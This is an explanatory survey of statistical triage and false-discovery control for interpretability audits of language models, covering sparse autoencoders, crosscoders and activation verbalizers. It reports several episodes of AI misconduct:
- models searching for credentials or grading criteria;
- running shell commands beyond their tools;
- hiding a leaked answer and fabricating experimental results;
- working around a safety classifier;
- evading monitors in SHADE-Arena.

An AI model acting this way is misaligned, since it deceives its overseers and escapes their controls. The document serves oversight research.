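# Triage and false discovery control for anomalies flagged by interpretability audits

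## What an interpretability audit flags, and why most flags can be false

An interpretability audit searches a language model's internal activity for signs of deception, hidden goals or other faults that may not show in the model's answers. Software does most of the searching and can flag thousands of items for review in a single run. People have time to check only a small fraction of these flags, and most may be false. False discovery control is the branch of statistics that limits the share of false flags. Triage is deciding which flags to check first and which to leave unchecked.

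Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a practice audit. Anthropic taught a version of its Claude 3.5 Haiku model that reward models (the AI systems that score answers during training) make 52 errors, and trained it to exploit most of them. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. Anthropic also trained the model never to admit its reasons. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its history. Three found the hidden objective, and the best of them did so by searching the model's internal features for suspicious concepts.

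### Activations, features and labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still used in experiments, the list has 768 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because it rises in unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers, and gives each concept a direction, which is a particular combination of many numbers.

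A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large dictionary. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the common training objective. From an activation vector h the network computes a list of feature strengths z, then rebuilds h as b + Dz, where b is a fixed offset and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the average of

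‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features, with weight λ. After training, only a few features are active on any one token.

This objective doesn't reward finding the concepts the model actually uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that one concept can be spread over several features, and that a specialised feature can take over part of a broader one. An inactive feature therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent.

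*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) puts the usual size of the dictionaries at between 100,000 and 10 million features per model. That is too many for people to read, so a language model writes the labels. It receives the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description, often just a noun phrase. A judge model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. The label's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

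A label can score highly and still apply to more than one feature. McCann reanalysed 722 features that human experts had annotated and found only 235 distinct labels. About 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". McCann expects machine-written labels to be shared at least as often, but did not measure this. McCann and the survey also raise a more basic worry. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on models with random, untrained weights received label scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models.

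Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's description as a hypothesis about its behaviour. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) does the same, and checks automatically generated names against held-out examples, altered prompts and causal tests. A feature labelled "deception" is therefore a candidate finding that still needs confirmation.

### Flagged features and flagged transcripts

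Audits flag both features and transcripts, and the two kinds of flag are easy to confuse. A flagged feature is a part of the model that may matter for some behaviour. Its null hypothesis, the claim that the evidence must overturn, is typically that the feature's activity is unrelated to that behaviour. A flagged transcript is the record of one conversation, or of one run by an AI agent, in which something bad may have happened. Its null hypothesis is that the transcript is ordinary.

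Audits can also use features to flag transcripts. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it flagged training transcripts on which chosen features were unusually active. Other audits use probes, which are classifiers trained directly on activations. A transcript flag can be correct even if the feature behind it is poorly labeled, because the flag concerns an event that someone can look up in the record, while a claim about a feature often has no such record to check.

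### The error rates

A detector can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a flag on an ordinary item, and a false negative is a real problem that gets no flag. Four rates describe how often this happens:

- The base rate is the share of all tested items that are real problems, before any test.
- Recall is the share of real problems that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of ordinary items that it flags.
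- Precision is the share of flags that are real.

People confuse the false positive rate with precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. A false positive rate of 1% means that 1% of ordinary items get flagged, but more than 90% of the flags in the same audit can still be wrong.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false flags among all flags kept. If R flags are kept and V of them are false, the FDR is the average of V / max(R, 1) over imagined repeats of the whole audit, so an audit that keeps no flags counts as zero. A method with an FDR target of 10% keeps this average at or below 10% if its assumptions hold, but the false share in any single audit may be higher. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) selected 129 features of a small model at that target, and overstates the guarantee by saying that researchers can report at most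 10% of those discoveries as false.

An older and stricter standard is the family-wise error rate, the chance of making even one false flag. Suppose an auditor tests 32,768 features and allows each ordinary feature a 1% chance of being flagged. If nearly all the features are ordinary, the audit will produce about 300 false flags, and its family-wise error rate will be almost 100%. The simplest way to hold that rate at 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. Each feature then needs a score so extreme that chance would produce it only about 1.5 times in a million. Real but weaker signals miss that threshold. An FDR limit of 10% allows many of them to be flagged, but up to ten of every hundred flags will be false on average.

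The FDR can never exceed the family-wise rate, because the share of flags that are false is zero when there are no false flags and at most one when there are some. Limiting the family-wise rate makes sense when one flag is enough to stop a model's release, since a single false flag could then stop it. If a flag only puts a feature in a queue for further tests, limiting the FDR makes more sense, because missing a problem is usually worse than running an unnecessary test.

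### How the base rate drives precision

The SAE in Enkhbayar's study had 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. Suppose, for illustration, that 33 of those features, about one in a thousand, are real problems. A detector that catches 90% of real problems and wrongly flags 1% of the other features would flag about 30 of the 33 real problems and about 327 of the 32,735 ordinary features. Only 30 of the 357 flags would be real, a precision of about 8%.

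The detector stays exactly the same in every row of the next table. Only the number of real problems changes.

| Real problems among 32,768 features | Real problems flagged | Ordinary features flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 3 | about 328 | below 1% |
| 33 | about 30 | about 327 | about 8% |
| 330 | about 297 | about 324 | about 48% |

With base rate π, recall r and false positive rate f, the general formula is

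precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When real problems are rare, precision depends mostly on the ratio of π to f, so cutting the false positive rate to a tenth helps about as much as a base rate ten times higher. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates precision for 100,000 hypothetical interactions. At a base rate of 0.1%, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 0.1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.4%. The auditor can try to lower f, but the base rate depends on the model and how it is used, and nobody knows it in advance.

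Plausible base rates for transcripts vary widely in published figures. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) put nine models through simulated office and shopping tasks under pressure and used an AI judge to compare each model's reports with what it had done. Among the runs it could decide, the judge found deception in 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none of 472 for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic monitored early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code. The true rate could be higher because the monitoring may have missed some, and Anthropic adds that the rate may be higher in other uses. At one in a million, the detector from the example would produce around 11,000 false flags for each real one.

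The detector's assumed performance is also generous. In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tested a probe for false statements that reached an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a random real case had a 97.9% chance of scoring above a random ordinary one. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs, and at 2% it caught 56.8%. These percentages are rough because there were only 37 such runs. They also set the false positive rate per turn, not per run. In a run of 16 turns, the average in their benchmark, a 1% chance at every turn gives about a 15% chance of at least one false flag, if the turns are independent.

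In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a better probe on a much larger and more varied collection of falsehoods. They tested it on two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them is lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%. Among 100,000 transcripts with 100 real lies, those rates would give 94 true flags and about 3,000 false ones, a precision of 3%. This precision is lower than in the feature example, despite the higher recall, because the false positive rate is three times as high.

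AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if most of its flags are false because real anomalies are rare. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, and notes that checking only high-value decisions can raise the effective base rate. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start to ignore the real ones, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue.

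### What a true flag still leaves open

Any flag raises the questions of whether the signal is more than chance, whether the model uses it, and whether it matters for safety. The evidence that a feature's signal is more than chance can be very strong even if the model doesn't use the signal and it doesn't matter for safety.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report such a case in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences of the type "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model got 61 wrong. They tested which of 24,576 features were more or less active on the failures than on the successes. Because they meant to read the significant features by hand, they limited the family-wise error rate rather than the FDR. 146 features passed. The strongest had an average activation of 10.28 on failures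 and 0.18 on successes. Its automatic label was about cryptographic keys, with a score of 96 out of 100.

The feature was responding to the words "the keys", which replaced "a drink" in 45 of the sentences. The model failed on 42 of those and on only 19 of the other 255. If thoughts of encryption were disturbing the model's grammar, removing the feature from the activations should have raised accuracy on the 45 sentences, but when the two researchers removed it, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. In five repeats with newly generated sentences, the feature ranked first only once, though the model had trouble with "the keys" every time. The correlation was real, but the experiment gave no evidence that the feature caused the failures. One failed removal does not fully rule out a causal role, since, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, a model with redundant pathways can lose a feature it uses and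 still behave the same way.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a general reason to expect such cases. Ordinary prompts move the activations only in certain directions, so two models could respond identically to every natural activation but differently when someone pushes the activations in a new direction. No statistic that uses only natural activations and outcomes can distinguish the two models, regardless of its error control.

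Guo and colleagues also tested features from a list filtered with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the standard method for limiting the FDR. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish" in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but the wider results are consistent with it. Across four models, predictions from the observed correlations got the direction of a removal's effect right in 17% to 35% of cases when there was an effect, counting a prediction of no change as wrong. Predictions from the model's own gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, got it right in 91% to 97%.

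FDR methods therefore address only the question of chance, not the other two, unless the test itself rests on an intervention. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), for example, attaches statistical guarantees to experiments that change a model's internals, and the guarantees remain valid after repeated looks at the results. In such experiments, "more than chance" refers to the effect of the change, so the statistics also bear on whether the model uses the feature. But as Enkhbayar points out, measuring the effects of thousands of interventions does not by itself correct for the number of tests.

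Deciding whether a signal matters for safety means judging its consequences, and proof that it affects behaviour may not be enough. In one session, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not received. When Anthropic replayed the session and amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model searched less, often because it stopped and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, because the model then went about the task by ordinary means. An auditor who knows the feature's label and effect still cannot tell whether a model in which it is more active is more dangerous or less.

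## How automated pipelines produce flags

An audit pipeline takes in transcripts, or whole models, and returns a list short enough for people to read. The method depends on what the auditor knows beforehand. If the auditor has a list of worrying concepts, software can search every transcript for them. Comparing the model with an earlier one can reveal anything new, including things nobody thought to list. The newest tools translate activations into English, and a person or machine then checks the text for signs of trouble.

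### Monitoring for chosen concepts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that came out with the model in April, describes a pipeline for monitoring post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic had already trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The pipeline then worked as follows:

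1. Anthropic listed concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Software built contrastive pairs for the concepts, meaning texts that differ mainly in whether the concept is present, and used them to pick out matching features. Researchers added features that had caught their attention in earlier investigations.
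2. At intervals, the pipeline sampled transcripts from training and recorded the highest activation that each chosen feature reached anywhere in each transcript.
3. It compared this maximum with the scores of a calibration set and flagged the transcript if the maximum was in the 99th percentile.
4. A Claude-based program grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. Anthropic dropped clusters in which the feature was active for a dull reason, for example because the model was only reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character.
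5. Anthropic filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour, and people read the worst.

The maximum is a sensible score because a deceptive act may take up only a few tokens out of thousands, and an average would hide it. But the maximum doesn't record the order of events, which can matter. In a session that Anthropic examined separately, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying feature was active while it wrote the query, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active only after the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. A reviewer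 can separate the accident from the cover-up by reading the activations token by token, but not from the maximum alone.

For any one feature, about 1% of ordinary transcripts will pass the threshold in step 3 even if nothing is wrong, so the later steps have to do most of the sorting between good and bad transcripts. Dropping whole clusters saves a lot of reading, but if the program puts a real case of deception in a cluster of fiction, dropping that cluster discards the case too.

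The sorting program also belongs to the same family as the model under test, and might go easy on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a test of this bias. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when the researchers told it that another Claude had produced them. That difference is too small to matter much unless many transcripts score close to the cutoff.

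Anthropic published a few of the episodes the pipeline found for Mythos Preview. In one, the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature for "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. In another, the model was working on a task in a web browser, concluded that its tools were not enough, and used the desktop's application finder to run shell commands directly. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active at the time.

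In another episode, a bug in the training set-up left the model without a tool for deleting files it had to delete, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this workaround. Whether that flag is false depends on what the auditor wants to find. The workaround was valid, but Anthropic was still concerned that training on the episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as moral ones. An auditor who wants to report a false-flag rate has to decide beforehand how to count such cases.

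Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the pipeline revealed, but never used the feature activations as a training signal. Training a model directly against a detector could teach it to evade the detector while keeping the behaviour.

The card does not report how many flags this pipeline produced or estimate how many were false, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many flags the published episodes came from. The card does report a false positive rate of about 2% for a different monitor, which reads an agent's transcript. That rate comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which some agents receive a harmful side task along with an ordinary one. The researchers could measure it because they decided which agents received the side task and so knew the right answer for every transcript, which they do not know for transcripts from real training.

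Later cards describe new methods but only partly fill this gap. The September card lists ten patterns of behaviour that a newer pipeline found, but again gives no count of flags or false-flag rate. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic published the share of transcripts that reached a given score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the details. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects a state, such as awareness of being tested, to a concrete choice the model makes. For awareness of being tested, 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

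The 43% is a flag rate. Estimating the share of transcripts in which the model really acted on such awareness requires the judge's error rates. For example, a judge that caught every real case but wrongly gave a 6 or more to 10% of the other transcripts would report 43% when the true share was 37%. cheema objects that the card's wording leaves even the prevalence unclear, and that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. The second objection matters more for triage, because a reviewer would want to treat a model that behaves better under observation quite differently from one that notices the test and behaves the same.

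### Comparing two models

Concept monitoring finds only what someone thought to list, but model diffing, which compares two models' internals, needs no list. Both models process the same text, and software compares their features and flags those that are more active in one model or present in only one. Someone still has to find out what behaviour each flagged feature goes with. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare diffing to the way programmers review only the lines that changed between two versions of a program. They suggest that diffing could have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o before the public saw it, though this is hypothetical.

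Diffing is easiest between two snapshots of the same model. Their activations have the same number of dimensions and largely the same directions, so one dictionary can work for both, and an auditor can rank features by how much their average activity has changed. As Jiralerspong and Bricken note, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) used diffing to track how evaluation-aware behaviour emerged during training. If features for tests or staged situations become more active as training continues, good behaviour in later safety tests may partly be a response to being tested.

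Anthropic made a similar comparison between Mythos Preview and its base model, giving both the same opening text. Directions associated with emotions were mostly about equally active in both models, while those associated with rigour and careful thinking were more active after training.

In the same investigation, the effect of a single feature on behaviour often changed during post-training, so a feature could become more active and mean something different by the end. Anthropic also struggled to find a clear relation between how much a feature's activity had changed and how strongly it affected behaviour. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases from the unwanted behaviour explained more than the features did. A long list of changed features can therefore omit the cause of a changed behaviour or rank it low.

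Comparing models from different developers is harder. Their activations have different lengths, and there is no reason for direction 12 in one to have anything to do with direction 12 in the other. A crosscoder, a method from 2024, extends the SAE to this case. Two encoders, one for each model, convert the activations into a single shared list of feature strengths, of which only the strongest stay active. Two decoders then rebuild each model's activations from that list. Every feature i thus has two directions, dᵢᴬ for model A and dᵢᴮ for model B, and their relative lengths show how far the feature belongs to A:

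Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 1 means the feature helps rebuild only model A, a value near 0 means it helps rebuild only model B, and a value near 0.5 means the models share it.

In practice, the extreme values are rare. The crosscoder is trained to reconstruct both models' activations, so a feature that helps with both lowers the error more than a feature that helps with one. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Even the 500 features most biased toward Llama averaged 0.89, which means the Llama direction was only about eight times as long as the Qwen one. An auditor who wants exclusive features therefore has to choose a cutoff and accept some features that still partly belong to both models.

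Their alternative, the dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC), divides the dictionary before training starts. One part is for model A only, one for model B only, and the remainder is for both. If zᴬ, zᴮ and zˢ are the feature strengths in these parts, the main training objective is to minimise

‖hᴬ − Dᴬ[zᴬ, zˢ]‖² + ‖hᴮ − Dᴮ[zᴮ, zˢ]‖²

where hᴬ and hᴮ are the two models' activations and the columns of Dᴬ and Dᴮ are the feature directions. Errors in rebuilding model B have no influence on the features reserved for A, so the pressure on those features to become shared goes away.

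A DFC makes some features exclusive to one model by construction, but this does not guarantee that the concepts behind them are exclusive. The crosscoder can lower its error on model A by using an A-only feature for a concept that both models represent. A flag from a DFC therefore still needs a test against the null hypothesis that the other model has the concept too.

To measure how often such errors happen, Jiralerspong and Bricken built an artificial case with known answers. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions and made 2.5% exclusive to imaginary model A and another 2.5% exclusive to imaginary model B, for a total of 102 exclusive concepts. Each model's activations were the sum of the few concepts present at that moment. They also applied a random transformation to model B's concept directions to imitate a different architecture. They trained a DFC, a standard crosscoder and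 a third variant, which sets aside some features as shared, on 800 million pairs of activations, and averaged the results over five runs.

The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either of the other two designs. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which the two researchers consider the most likely case for real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC. In most settings, the DFC also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in a part reserved for one model, and others were features that matched no concept.

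Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety audit should accept this trade, because missing a real difference is worse than flagging too many. They add that features matching no concept may be easy to filter out in real models, since an automatic label for such a feature should predict its activity poorly. Shared concepts in the wrong part are harder to filter out, because they can have good labels and a label score doesn't show whether the other model has the same concept.

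The argument is sound as long as somebody can check the extra flags, but there can be thousands of them. The dictionary for Llama and Qwen had 131,072 features, and 5% of that is about 6,500. At ten minutes per feature, one person would need more than a thousand hours to read them. The researcher also sets the size of the reserved parts, and with it the number of flags, before the audit begins. The true share of exclusive concepts was known in the artificial test, but it isn't known for real models. If the reserved parts are larger than the real differences between the models, the spare features have to represent something else.

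Llama and Qwen had no ground truth to compare against, so Jiralerspong and Bricken checked exclusivity separately. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. For each feature, they steered the first model with the feature's direction and the second with the translated direction, and a Claude model judged how similar the answers were. The less similar the answers, the higher the exclusivity score, up to 5. Among features that were active, interpretable and clear in their effects, those from the DFC's reserved parts scored 5 more often than the most one-sided features of the standard crosscoder. A poor map could also produce a score of 5 by failing to carry over a concept that both models have. But shared features got nearly identical scores under the two methods, which makes it less likely that the map explains the difference between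 the methods.

The DFC found a feature in Qwen that controls censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. A second comparison found a mechanism in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The standard crosscoder found only a broader, less exclusive version of the Chinese feature. The DFC found these features without a list of concepts, and steering with them changed the models' answers in the expected direction. But a difference between models isn't necessarily a fault, and OpenAI presumably intended its model to refuse to copy protected text. A search for differences would also miss a fault that both models share, because it would end up in the shared part of the dictionary.

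### Putting activations into words

An activation verbalizer is a language model that receives the activation vector for a single token and writes a few short paragraphs about what the vector represents. Unlike feature-based methods, it doesn't need a fixed dictionary of features or someone to label them.

The difficulty is how to train one, because no one has a set of activations with correct descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, solve this by adding a second model, the reconstructor, which reads the description and tries to recover the original vector. The two together form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text. If h is the activation and z the description, training minimises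 the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and earns a higher reward the closer the guess comes to h.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. Without further training, the verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers first train the pair on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of text snippets. After this, the reconstructions account for about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average and 100% is perfect. Reinforcement learning then raises the figure to between 60% and 80%.

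This objective rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs confabulate, making claims about the text that are plainly false. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved, so more training of the same kind is unlikely to fix the problem.

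The researchers then looked for signs that separate true claims from false ones. They ran the NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract and judge each checkable claim. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other details, and most false claims were still related to the subject. Claims that recurred at several of the last ten tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers also removed claims from a description one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average, but the results were too noisy to determine whether any single claim was true.

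This leads to a working rule, which Anthropic also follows in the Mythos Preview card, of trusting themes that recur across tokens and distrusting details that appear only once. The evidence for this rule comes from claims about the text, because a judge can check those. The claims that matter most in an audit are about the model's own state, for example that it suspects it is being tested, and no one can check those directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't cover such claims. Repetition also isn't independent confirmation. Neighbouring tokens carry much of the same information, and the same verbalizer describes all of them, so it may repeat a mistake as easily as a correct description.

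The position of a theme in a transcript can matter as much as its frequency. In one test of Opus 4.6, a user asked for a calculation with the answer 491, and a rigged tool returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces the influence of SAE features on an output, supported the explanation that the model had worked out the answer before the tool replied and relied on its own result. An automated search for the word "deception" would have flagged this transcript, and a reviewer who read only the flagged token could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

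NLAs have also led researchers to causes they weren't looking for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA descriptions referred to the eventual language long before the model switched to it, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

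Using an NLA as a detector requires turning its prose into a yes or no. To detect awareness of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, produce a description for each, and have a grader model look for signs that the model believes it is in a test. They flag the transcript if at least one description is positive. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. This tested how well the grader reads the descriptions, but did not test whether the descriptions are right.

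The detector also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary work in Claude Code. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic used clustering to remove flags with the same kind of mundane cause in the Mythos Preview pipeline. Counting both as false flags gives a false positive rate of 4%, but with so few transcripts the true rate could plausibly range from below 1% to about 14%.

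The newer pipeline in the September card combines an NLA with an AI investigator. Anthropic started from transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of Mythos 5.1. A Claude-based investigator with access to an NLA read each transcript and looked for places where the internal state differed from what the model had written, or went beyond it. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups. Each behaviour was also rated on a five-point scale for how much the internal state revealed about the model's motives.

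In one case the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs" the second version won decisively. At those tokens the NLA described the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". The transcript shows that the model had no tools and so could not have run the code, which lets an auditor confirm the flag without trusting the NLA. No such check is available in another case, where the model gave sensible support to an emotionally dependent user over many simulated months while the NLA's descriptions at several tokens referred to a graded exercise. Much later, the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a roleplay or a test, which is some evidence for the earlier descriptions.

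Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns pointed to significant misalignment, but that conclusion is based on transcripts that a behavioural monitor had already flagged. Starting from flagged transcripts raises the base rate, so more of the investigator's findings should be worth reading. However, the investigator never receives transcripts in which the model behaved normally on the surface and gave the monitor no reason to flag them.

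An NLA and an SAE can also give different impressions of the same event, which helps a reviewer. In a session with Mythos Preview, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. SAE features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, but the NLA verbalizer's descriptions presented the workaround as a legitimate way to do the task. Anthropic's interpretation of the two together is that the features track the model getting around a check but don't show that it regards this as wrong. A reviewer with only the features might have classified the transcript as deliberate wrongdoing.

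### Why demand is growing

Most monitoring of AI models still depends on reading what they write, including their reasoning before an answer. That works less well if more of the reasoning happens only in the activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published by Anthropic on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) gives this as a main reason the interpretability team changed direction. The team used to focus on the long-term project of explaining neural networks completely. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations.

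Lindsey cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The September card reports similar evidence. On SHADE-Arena, with prompts chosen to bring out its stealth, Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful side task undetected in 16% to 17% of attempts even when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25% when the monitor could not. Anthropic also observed that the model wrote very little reasoning in this test, even at its highest effort setting, so the monitor had little to read.

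The other reason is real incidents. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such cases want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and its written record may not show this. Interest extends beyond Anthropic. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, opens with the July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Goodfire built probes that detect reward hacking from activations and need little enough compute to run in real time.

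Investigations and monitoring put very different demands on the same tools. An investigation starts from an event that everyone agrees took place, so a few misleading features waste only some hours of work. When a monitor runs on all of a model's traffic, the base rate of real problems is very low.

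## Turning an anomaly score into a p-value

Detectors report scores on arbitrary scales, so a score alone doesn't show whether anything is wrong. An activation of 9 on a deception feature is alarming if ordinary transcripts rarely go above 2, but not if one in five of them reaches 9. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) points out that a detector can rank cases well from most to least unusual while its users still don't know how often a given threshold will flag a normal case.

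A p-value is the probability of an anomaly score at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. To calculate it, the auditor first has to decide what scores a harmless case would produce. This is the hardest step, because each choice tests a different null hypothesis, and no later correction can fix a bad choice. The arithmetic after that is simple.

### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner divides the scanned volume into small cubes called voxels. The researchers tested 8,064 voxels for a difference in signal between the photographs and rest, at a p-value threshold of 0.001. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster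 inside the salmon's brain cavity.

Chance alone would put about eight of 8,064 voxels past that threshold. Neighbouring voxels also tend to pass together, partly because standard processing smooths the image, so false positives can look like an active region. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even with the FDR or the family-wise error rate relaxed to 25%. In the full paper that followed the poster, Bennett and colleagues found that about a quarter of the 260 relevant studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had reported results without any correction.

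The null hypothesis that a voxel's signal is the same during the photographs as during rest was sensible. The mistake was testing thousands of voxels at a threshold meant for one test, and a standard correction fixed this.

### Findings from networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a harder version of the problem. Probes, SAEs and several other methods have produced plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing.

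One of its experiments uses film reviews and BERT, an older Google language model. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to separate positive from negative reviews, then did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probe on the trained model easily beat random guessing at every layer. But it was not significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer, although the later layers showed an upward trend. Much of the information was already in the words, so a review that contains "awful" is fairly easy to classify even after random layers have scrambled it.

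Correcting for the number of tests would not have changed the first result, because the advantage over guessing was real and large. But guessing was the wrong baseline for a claim about what BERT had learned.

Even with a good null, several explanations can still fit the results. The paper gives the example of a tiny model that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Removing either node alone doesn't change the output, so "the model uses node A" and "the model uses node B" fit equally well. Setting either node to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which shows that both nodes matter. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the explanations.

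For SAEs, the main evidence comes from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). In the largest Pythia model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the automatic label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The label score does measure something, because a control that replaced every word with fresh random noise scored close to chance. But features that respond to particular words can score high, and a random network can have such features.

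Features from random networks were mostly active on one token or a few, while features from the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The label scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average label score is weak evidence that SAE features reflect something the model learned, not that the features are meaningless.

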